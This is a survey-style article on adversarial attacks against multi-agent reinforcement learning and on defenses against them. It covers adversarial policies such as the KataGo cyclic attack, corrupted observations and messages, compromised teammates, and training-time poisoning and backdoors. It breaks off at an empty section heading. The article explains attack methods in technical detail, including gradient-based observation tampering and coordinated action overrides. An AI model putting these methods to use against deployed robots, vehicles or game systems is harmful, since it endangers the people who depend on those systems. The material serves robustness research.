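# Adversarial attacks on multi-agent reinforcement learning and defenses against them

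## What a learned multi-agent policy is and where an attacker can act

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is anything that observes, acts and receives rewards, such as a player in a board game, a simulated robot or the controller of one set of traffic lights. Agents may compete, as Go programs do, or cooperate, as a fleet of warehouse robots would. Each agent learns a policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network.

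An attacker can make an image classifier name the wrong object by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. In 2017 Huang and colleagues showed that similar changes to an agent's observations mislead policies trained by reinforcement learning. An attacker has more options in a shared environment, because each policy's input includes the behavior of other agents. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed attacks on trained systems while they run, and the defenses against them. They found plenty of work on single agents but little on multi-agent learning.

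The subject got its own workshop in December 2023, *Multi-Agent Security* at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The call for papers (MASEC, 2023) listed adversarial attacks and defenses first among its example topics. Two of the organizers and many co-authors then wrote a research agenda, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026). It shifts the focus to agents that exchange free-form messages and are built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its main thesis is that security in such systems is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe system. The agenda is more useful for framing the problem than as a source of evidence, because it treats opponents trained to defeat a reinforcement-learning policy as one threat among many and gives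 only one sentence to learning teams that must tolerate treacherous members.

### Markov games and self-play

The standard model of several agents acting together is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. At each step the game is in some state, which contains everything that matters for what happens next. All agents choose actions at once. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and every agent receives a reward, which is simply a number. For two players, an attacker $\alpha$ and a victim $\nu$, the game is

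$$M=(S,(A_\alpha,A_\nu),T,(R_\alpha,R_\nu)),$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions open to each player, $T$ is the transition function and $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are the rewards. The victim is the trained agent (or team) under attack.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition of return, the sum of rewards with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

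The reward functions determine the type of game. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, the game is zero-sum. If all players receive the same reward, it is cooperative. A game between two teams is mixed, because teammates share a reward while the two teams have opposed rewards.

A common way to train agents for competitive games is self-play, in which an agent plays against current or past copies of itself. Self-play needs no human opponents, and the difficulty rises as the agent improves. But the agent meets only the opponents that its own training produces, so its policy can beat all of them and still have no sensible response to a position that none of them created.

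### Teams that share a reward

Agents in a team rarely observe the whole state. A robot has only its own camera, and a traffic controller has only the sensors at its own junction. The usual model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Standen and colleagues write as $(I,S,\{A_i\},T,\{\Omega_i\},O,R)$. Here $I$ is the set of agents, $A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$, and $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations it can receive. The function $O$ determines which observations the agents get, and all agents share the single reward $R$.

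Designers often train such a team together and then run its members separately. During training, one computer has access to every agent's observations and can share network parameters among the agents or score their joint behavior with a common evaluator. In operation, each agent acts on its own observations and any messages it receives. One method in the survey, Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning, also trains the agents in what to communicate. It connects their networks directly, so that the error signal from a receiver's poor decision also corrects the sender, and replaces that connection with discrete messages once training ends.

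Unless the designers deliberately included hostile agents, a policy trains only with teammates that pursue the shared reward, so it does not learn to discount a message or work around a teammate that behaves badly.

The Dec-POMDP doesn't include an attacker, since all its agents share one reward. Standen and colleagues therefore extend the Markov game with a function that replaces an agent's true observation $o_i$ with an altered one, $o'_i$. They set three limits on this function: how much it may change any element, which elements it may change, and in which states it may be applied. For example, an attacker might be able to shift the readings of two range sensors by at most 5%, and only when the robot is near a wall. Results on observation attacks mean little without these limits, because an attacker who can rewrite every observation at every step can make almost any policy fail.

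### Points of attack

The least intrusive attacker plays as an opponent and alters no data. It takes only actions that the rules allow any player, choosing ones that lead the victim into situations it handles badly. A policy trained to do this against a particular victim is called an adversarial policy. Standen and colleagues judged this the most feasible form of attack, because it requires only a place in the game, but also the most difficult to carry out. They expected it to be the least effective, but their survey lists a measured comparison of points of attack as future work.

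In a team, the attacker's corresponding position is that of a compromised agent, a teammate whose observations, messages or actions the attacker controls or alters. With full control, the attacker can act against the team's interest and lie to it. The survey describes an experiment in which Blumenkamp and colleagues fixed the policies of a communicating team and then trained a self-interested agent to send it messages. The agent harmed the team as a side effect of pursuing its own reward. Where several members are compromised, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite the usual practice in computer security of assuming the worst and treating them all as under one adversary's control.

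An attacker may instead leave every agent in place and tamper with their observations, messages or actions. An observation attack changes the input an agent receives before it acts, through a hacked sensor or a printed patch in the camera's view. A message attack intercepts and alters what agents send each other. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), for example, trained a model to generate the most damaging messages for a communicating team. Tampered messages can be harder to resist than false messages from an unknown sender, because they still seem to come from a trusted source. They can also be harder to notice because people often can't read the messages that agents have learned to send, so keeping changes too small to see matters much less. An action attack alters an action after the policy has chosen it, as when a hacked motor controller turns "brake" into "coast". The bad action harms the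 agent's performance, and the agent must then continue from a state it would not otherwise have entered.

How much the attacker knows about the victim matters as much as where the attack enters. With black-box access, the attacker can interact with the victim repeatedly but sees only its actions, not the network inside. Gray-box access also lets the attacker query the network, for example by submitting board positions and reading the probability of each move. Usage of these terms varies, and the survey has no gray-box category. With white-box access, the attacker can read the weights and compute gradients, which measure how much each part of the input affects the output. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) uses gradients to attack communicating teams. For each message an agent receives, the attack adds up the sensitivity of the agent's output to that message. It alters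 the messages with the highest totals, targets the agent most exposed to them, and acts only when the total passes a threshold.

Attackers can also act during training, through poisoning. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* describes an attacker who alters both rewards and actions while the agents learn, and can steer them without knowing the environment or their learning algorithms. In a related attack, called a backdoor, the attacker plants a response that the trained agent gives only when a chosen trigger appears in its input.

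### Why a fixed victim makes the attack an ordinary learning problem

A deployed policy is usually fixed, so a game against it is easier to solve than one against a learning opponent, whose behavior changes as one adapts to it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. They use this fact to reduce the two-player game to a one-player problem.

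Suppose that the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed. In state $s$ it takes action $a_\nu$ with probability $\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)$, and nothing the attacker does will change those probabilities. The attacker can then average over the victim's possible actions and obtain a transition function that mentions only its own:

$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_\nu}\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu).$$

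The same substitution gives the attacker's expected reward for an action:

$$r_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_\nu}\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)\,R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu,s').$$

The victim has disappeared as a player and become part of the environment, on the same footing as gravity or friction. What is left for the attacker is to find

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r_\alpha\big(s^{(t)},a_\alpha^{(t)}\big)\right],$$

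with actions drawn from $\pi_\alpha$ and states from $T_\alpha$. This is the textbook objective of single-agent reinforcement learning, and any standard algorithm for it will serve as an attack. (If the victim's network has a memory, the contents of that memory count as part of the state. If the attacker cannot see the whole state, the problem becomes a partially observable one, which is harder but still has a single learner.)

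Black-box access is enough to train the attacker, because reinforcement learning requires only the chance to act and observe what follows. The attacker may know the rules of the game perfectly and still not know the transition function $T_\alpha$, which depends on the hidden policy $\pi_\nu$. The same reduction applies to a compromised teammate if the other members' policies are fixed and the attacker is rewarded for the team's losses.

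The argument does not hold if the victim keeps learning or its owner replaces the policy. A defender can use either as a defense, but each replacement policy is again a fixed victim while it is in service.

### Exploitability

An attacker who beats one victim has shown that this victim can lose. To say how badly it could lose, one needs the best possible opponent. In a zero-sum game, let $u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)$ be the attacker's expected return and $v_\alpha$ the value of the game to the attacker, meaning what it would get if both sides played optimally. The exploitability of the victim's policy is

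$$\text{expl}(\pi_\nu)=\max_{\pi_\alpha}u_\alpha(\pi_\alpha,\pi_\nu)-v_\alpha.$$

For example, in rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Optimal play is to choose each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose a victim plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a fifth of the time, which earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per round. Always playing rock earns 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Mixing the moves earns a weighted average of these payoffs, so always playing paper is the best response and the victim's exploitability is 0.3.

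*ApproxED* (2023) uses a version of the measure that covers all players at once. It measures how much they could gain if each changed strategy while the others kept theirs. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone.

Larger games have too many options to list as above, and calculating exploitability exactly requires a pass through the full tree of possible games. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead trained an opponent by search and reinforcement learning and used its winnings as the estimate. In small games, the estimate converged to the true value. In large games, the opponent learned to exploit strong agents, including one of the AlphaZero type, a design that learns board games by self-play.

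Apart from sampling error, such an estimate can be too low but not too high, because the maximum in the definition runs over all opponents and the trained attacker is only one of them. Suppose that training against the rock-heavy player had stalled at a policy that plays rock and paper equally often. That policy would earn 0.1 per round, a third of the true exploitability. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), trained opponents won about 1 unit per round of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, from an early version of an agent named Solly, but only about 0.25 from later versions. The later versions were clearly harder for those opponents to beat, but the opponents were small networks, with three layers of 64 units, and a better exploiter might have won more. Similarly, although a successful attack proves that a defense has a weakness, a defense may survive an attack only because the attacker was poor.

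### What the experiments measure

In competitive games, researchers usually report the attacker's win rate, which gives a lower bound on exploitability. In a symmetric game without draws, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an attacker who wins 75% of games averages 0.5 per game, so exploitability is at least 0.5. If draws are possible, the win rate depends on how the experimenter counts them.

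Exploitability is a less suitable measure in cooperative settings. Gleave and colleagues note that in a collaborative task such as driving, even the optimal policy may be exploitable, because drivers who share a road rely on one another. Researchers who study teams therefore measure the team's reward per episode with and without the attack. This comparison assumes that the team performed well before the attack. Standen and colleagues found that some teams scored higher under gradient-based attacks on their messages than without them, and concluded that those teams had not been well trained. Some researchers also measure a separate safety cost, such as the number of collisions, because a team can finish its task on time and still collide more often.

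Attack compute is the training steps or processor time used to find an attack, often given as a share of what the victim's own training took. It matters most for judging defenses. Replaying an old attack against a retrained victim takes almost no compute, but it tests little beyond that one attack. An adaptive attack, which the attacker prepares afresh against the defended victim, is a more serious test, and the compute it takes indicates how much harder the defense has made the victim to attack.

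A policy is robust if it keeps performing well during a disturbance, and resilient if it recovers afterwards. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found policies that had one property without the other. Some teams recovered well from unusual starting states, including those an attack had left them in, but failed under constant sensor noise. Others worked reliably through the noise but could not recover from unusual starting states, often because they had rarely encountered them in training. Measuring average performance only during an attack would miss this failure to recover.

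## Experiments with opponents trained to beat one fixed policy

### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues tested their attack in four two-player games between simulated robots. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop the runner. The other two games are sumo matches, one between humanoids and one between four-legged robots called ants. Each robot observes its own joints and the position of its opponent's joints.

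The victims were published policies that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The attacker trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It had black-box access to the victim and received a reward only at the end of each match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

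In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker and won 86% of matches, while the normal blocker trained through self-play won 47%. The attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To test whether seeing the attacker made the runner fall, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a constant value typical of the start of a match. The blinded runner won 99% of matches against the same attacker. The normal blocker now beat it 78% of the time, so it had not become a better player in general. The attacker had therefore won almost entirely by controlling what the runner observed.

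Gleave and colleagues found that unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough to make the victim fail, and that the attacker needed training to find behavior that did. They tested one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move at all. Both won less than 1% of matches in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo. They won 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend, where a kicker can miss without any help from the goalkeeper, so the attacker's wins in that game are weaker evidence. The trained attacker pushed the activations inside the victims' networks far from their normal range, but the random opponent pushed them almost as far and still usually lost.

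The attack worked less well in sumo, where a player who falls loses. The humanoid attacker learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of matches against two others, less than the best ordinary opponents. The attack did much worse still with four-legged "ant" robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the number of joint positions the attacker controls in the victim's input, 24 for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. That is plausible, but a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to knock off balance, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

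Gleave and colleagues first tried adversarial training as a defense. Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from about 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained against only the attacker forgot how to play against the normal blocker, while one retrained against both lost to the normal blocker only 9 percentage points more often than before. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the two retrained runners. These attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining had apparently removed the original confusion, since the new attackers needed physical contact to win.

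### The attack on KataGo

The robots played below human level, so they might have failed because they lacked skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested a far stronger victim, KataGo, a free Go program that enthusiasts and professionals have used for practice and analysis since 2019. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

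KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. The number of visits per move measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues' attacker started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Whenever the attacker's search reached a position where KataGo would move, it queried KataGo's network and drew a reply from the probabilities returned, whereas a program in self-play can predict replies with its own network. Querying KataGo's network requires gray-box access. This method slightly underestimates KataGo's strength, because the real program searches before it moves.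 Simulating that search would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

An attacker that loses every game has little to learn from, so it trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against versions that searched more.

The first attack exploited the scoring rules by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

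Repeating the training against the patched version of KataGo produced the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. An amateur would save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often dropped only one move before the capture.

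The cyclic attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, it won 72% of 50 games, with a margin of error of about 12 points because there were so few games. More search clearly helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

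A person can also learn the attack from the attacker's game records and then use it without access to KataGo's network. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, did this and won over 90% of games, without computer help, against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The bot's operator had chosen its search settings. Pelrine also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. Wang and colleagues call Pelrine an expert, while Tseng (2023), in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, calls Pelrine an amateur.

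### Why a weak player can beat a strong one

The cyclic attacker is a poor Go player. Amateurs beat it, and Adam Gleave told Scientific American that the researchers had beaten it "fairly easily". Yet the attacker beats KataGo, which beats the amateurs. The relationship is non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Similarly, in the robot experiments, blinding the runner made it worse against the normal blocker but far better against the attacker.

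Non-transitivity undermines the usual reason for trusting self-play, which is that a policy that beats its predecessors should also beat everyone they could beat. That would follow if players could be ranked in a single order of skill. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games come closer to such a ranking as skill rises, but the Go result is an exception at a very high level of skill.

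Testing an opponent against amateurs helps distinguish an attack from ordinary progress. A Go program that beat KataGo because of a better training method would also beat amateurs. An opponent that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

### Three defenses

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

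Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied this defense on later networks and added two of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighborhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained the transformer from scratch by self-play.

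The table gives the main results. Every attacker searched with 600 visits. The compute column covers all of an attacker's training, including the training of any earlier attacker it started from. The column lists the original attack at 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues gave a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo.

| Victim | Attacker | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as share of victim's |
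|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Same | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
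| Same | Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Same | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo's developer, commenting on the article *Beyond the Board*, explained that the same shape is often harmless in normal games and that the rule almost never matters. When the developer changed the rule, the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same.

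In February 2024 the developer added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the May 2023 attacker for another 293 GPU-days, using less than 1% of the compute used to train the new KataGo. The attacker learned to build a larger ring and won again. Pelrine copied this strategy by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

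The transformer result needs more caution because the attacker used more compute than the victim, which had received little training. Training the original attacker had taken about four times as much compute as training the victim, and the additional training took another 73% as much. The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can have the same weakness, but it doesn't show that an attacker can find the weakness from scratch with little compute. The transformer played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professionals. Pelrine beat it at 65,536 visits with a cyclic attack that was easier to carry out than those against KataGo.

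### Why old attacks were easy to stop and new ones were not

Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to train KataGo to resist attackers and 5,114 to train the attackers. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each attacker it trained with. It also kept beating earlier attackers, because their games stayed in its training data.

These lessons did not carry over to new attacks. As KataGo's developer pointed out, rings can vary in size, in the shape of the space inside them and in how many empty points surround each group. There are too many combinations to cover one by one. A human sees the same trick in all of them, but KataGo had to learn many cases separately, so an attacker needs only one that it has not learned.

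The defender also has to produce attacks to train against, which took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage. Their defenses did make KataGo harder to beat, though. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and its progress had stalled. Longer training might still have worked, since the original cyclic attacker made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

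### Is self-play the cause?

Several strong Go programs share the weakness, and all of them use convolutional networks and train by self-play. Because the transformer was also vulnerable, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely cause. Self-play may leave a program with a faulty way of judging whether a group is safe.

According to the developer, rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well, which supports part of this. In an early online discussion, *Go has been un-solved*, one commenter was more than 70% confident that convolutional networks and scarce data together explained the problem. The transformer experiment is evidence against the role of convolutional networks, but not against the role of scarce data.

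Still, this is an argument by elimination. All the victims in these experiments learned by self-play, so there is no otherwise identical program trained another way to compare them with. Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that deep learning in general is to blame. The nine-round experiment is also a problem for the self-play explanation, because KataGo played many games against attackers that built rings and still failed against new rings. Self-play can explain why KataGo had seen so few rings at first, but not why the later examples taught it so little that it could apply to new ones.

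Network design may matter somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested the cyclic attack on a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust than a similar convolutional one, but still vulnerable. A direct test of the self-play explanation would be to train the same network with and without self-play, then attack each version with equal compute.

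One alternative is population-based training, in which a policy learns against a varied group of opponents instead of copies of itself. Gleave and colleagues proposed a version that keeps adding new agents and trains each against a fixed opponent for a long time. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues also consider population methods promising, though Wang and colleagues expect them to need more computation than self-play. Czempin and Gleave wrote a 2022 workshop paper on the idea. None of the three larger studies tested it, so they don't show how much it would help a program like KataGo. The nine-round experiment suggests that the number of opponents may matter less than their variety. All nine attackers descended from the original one and built rings. The resulting KataGo beat the first eight but lost most games to the ninth at 4,096 visits.

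### KataGo since May 2024

The May 2024 network in the table was the last of an older design. KataGo's public training log lists a larger type of network that same month, more large networks in spring 2026 and a switch to transformers in August 2026. The log tracks playing strength but includes no tests against cyclic attacks. Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which could all share a weakness that none of them exploits.

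The 56% win rate at 65,536 visits therefore applies to the May 2024 network, not the current program. Neither greater strength alone nor the switch to transformers is evidence that the weakness is gone, though Tseng and colleagues say that a much deeper transformer than theirs might solve the problem.

### Attacks by a neutral third party

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers that belonged to neither side, unlike the direct opponents described above. They did this in battles in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator, where the attackers were other cars. With all the other policies fixed, the attack is again an ordinary learning problem, this time for a team of attackers.

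Neutral attackers may not know the victims' rewards or see the whole environment, so Peng and colleagues rewarded them for damage to the victims and delays to their task. A second network estimated the reward at each step from what the attackers could observe. They trained it so that its estimates for each episode added up to a score based on whether the victims had failed.

On four StarCraft maps, the victims' win rates fell from 95–100% to 0–10%. In a highway scenario with three victim cars and three attackers, the success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At an intersection with one victim and three attackers, it fell from 72% to 28%. The baseline in these comparisons was no attack, rather than neutral agents that stood still or moved at random. The results therefore show that neutral agents can do great harm, but not how much of it came from misleading the victims rather than getting in their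 way.

Peng and colleagues also tested several defenses. Retraining one StarCraft team against fixed attackers raised its win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but cut its win rate in normal play from 95% to 35%. The map given for this test differs between the paper's text and its table. With CAMP, a defense against tampering with the environment, the victim had a win rate of 6% on a simple StarCraft map and 44% at the intersection.

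PATROL, a form of adversarial training with a guarantee for two-player games, did better, with the victim winning 82% of battles under attack on the same simple map. When Peng and colleagues changed the density of attackers and retrained them, the victim's win rate fell to 38%.

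## Experiments on cooperating teams with corrupted inputs, messages or members

### Misleading one agent

An attacker can make every member of a team fail by corrupting just one. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a StarCraft II battle between two groups of five units. The game's built-in program controlled one group, and a team of agents trained with QMIX controlled the other. QMIX trains a network for each agent to estimate the value of its possible actions, and another network to combine these estimates into one for the whole team.

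The attacker altered only one unit's observations. Lin and colleagues first held the other four policies fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a new policy for this unit to minimize the team's reward. This policy picks the most harmful action in each situation. They then searched for a change to the unit's observation that would make its original network choose that action. The search used gradients to find pairs of input values that would raise the network's estimate for the harmful action and lower its estimates for the others. The first step requires only interaction with the team, but the second requires the weights of the unit's network.

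The attack reduced the team's win rate to 0%, from 98.9% according to the paper's summary or 99.8% according to its results table. Average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, almost exactly the same drop as when the attacker controlled the unit's actions directly. The unit's observation has 96 values between −1 and 1, and the attack changed them by a total of about 8.3 per step.

The team won only 3.4% of games when the same unit acted at random, so the learned actions explain little of the fall to 0%. A team of five is unlikely to win an even battle when one member stops being useful. The effect of the learned actions is clearer in the team's reward, which was 11.1 with random actions and 9.4 with learned ones.

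*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that doesn't need the agents' network weights and can switch targets during the battle. The attacker records the team's observations and actions and trains networks to imitate each agent. It then computes altered observations that mislead the imitations, and these usually mislead the original agents too. A separate policy chooses at every step which agent to mislead and which action to induce. The attacker can control agents' actions while preparing the attack, although Chen and colleagues call the setting strictly black-box.

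On a StarCraft map with nine units per side, the attack cut an undefended team's win rate from 100% to 0%, while Lin and colleagues' method left it at 25%. A team of 27 still won 28% of its battles, down from 94%.

Chen and colleagues also attacked teams trained with ROMANCE, a defense that Yuan and colleagues published in 2023. ROMANCE trains a team against a varied set of attackers, each of which overrides one agent's action at a time. On the nine-unit map, the defended team won 91% of battles when it wasn't attacked and none when it was. The attack was adaptive, because the attacker learns from its target's behavior. It was also harsher than the attacks ROMANCE prepares a team for, because it altered an observation at every step, whereas ROMANCE limits the number of attacks per battle.

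### Turning teammates' reactions against them

A compromised agent can harm its team by doing its own job badly or by causing its teammates to act badly. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack of the second kind. The attacker controls one agent's actions and has no access to its teammates' networks. It sees the full state of a simulated environment during training, but acts only on its own observations once deployed.

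The attacker needs a reward for influencing its teammates. One candidate is mutual information, which measures how much the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ reveals about teammate $i$'s next action $a_i$:

$$I(a_\alpha;a_i)=H(a_i)-H(a_i\mid a_\alpha).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and both terms are also conditioned on the current state and the teammates' current actions. But the attacker can raise this quantity without influencing anyone, just by choosing actions that match what its teammate was about to do anyway, which reduces the second term.

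Li and colleagues therefore dropped the second term. They trained a network to predict each teammate's next action and averaged its predictions over the actions the attacker might take. The attacker earned a reward for bringing this average close to a harmful target action. A second agent learned by trial and error to choose the combination of targets that would damage the team most.

The attack did more damage than four earlier methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. In a StarCraft battle of ten units against eleven, the attacker's teammates arrived in separate groups and fired at different enemies instead of concentrating on one.

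Li and colleagues also tested the attack on ten small physical robots that had learned to gather in one place. Under the earlier attacks, the compromised robot drove away and the others gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the other nine robots left the group to join the compromised one. The experiment shows that the attack can influence other robots in hardware as well as in simulation, although only one responded here.

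Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack on one agent and the teammates that come to help it. The attacker overrides the action of a randomly chosen agent, then spends the next three steps overriding the actions of the agents most likely to respond, such as a unit that would move to protect the first. It selects the agents whose estimates of the value of their actions would shift most after the first attack. It also uses a learned model of the game to predict when the whole sequence would harm the team most. The attack requires the team's value networks and control over several agents' actions, which is far more access than Li and colleagues assumed.

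Lee and colleagues published the Wolfpack attack together with a defense called WALL, which trains a team under Wolfpack attacks. The table gives average win rates over six StarCraft maps. The single-agent attackers are the kind that ROMANCE trains against.

| How the team trained | No attack | Random attacks | Single-agent attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attacks | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
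| Against random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Teams trained with ROMANCE did well against its own kind of attacker, but against Wolfpack they did no better than teams trained with random attacks. Training against varied attackers that strike one agent at a time evidently did not prepare a team for a coordinated attack. Teams trained with WALL did well against all three kinds of attack, including the two they had not trained on.

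Lee and colleagues used attackers from independent training runs, so the WALL teams had not faced those attackers before. But Wolfpack attackers from different runs still follow the same plan, and Lee and colleagues did not report an attack designed to get around WALL.

### Making teammates disagree

Teammates who see the same situation differently may fail to coordinate, even if each acts sensibly on what it sees. For example, two robots that must intercept a moving object together will miss it if each sees it in a different place. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) used this idea to design an observation attack in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The attacker can read and alter the agents' observations but has no access to their actions, rewards or networks.

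The attacker first trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from those of its teammates, $o_{-i}$. Low prediction error indicates that the agents' observations agree. The attacker then looks for changes $\delta$ that make the error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|f(o_{-i}+\delta_{-i})-(o_i+\delta_i)\big\|^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $\epsilon$ is the most that any single input value may change. Observations from 1,000 steps of play were enough to train an effective attack.

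Andam and colleagues tested the attack on 22 tasks. In one, three agents collect food on a small grid that all of them can see. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the attack made episodes 104% longer when all three had to act on the food at the same moment, but only 52% longer when they did not. This would be expected if disagreement causes the harm. In two of the six StarCraft tasks, the attack was nearly as effective as one that used the team's weights.

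Andam and colleagues also tried a simpler attack for an attacker who cannot even read the observations. It adds a fixed pattern to each agent's input, and the patterns are orthogonal so that they push the agents in unrelated directions. The attack was more effective than random noise in many of the food-collecting and warehouse tasks, but only slightly more effective in several StarCraft battles. They did not test defenses against either attack.

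### False messages and filters

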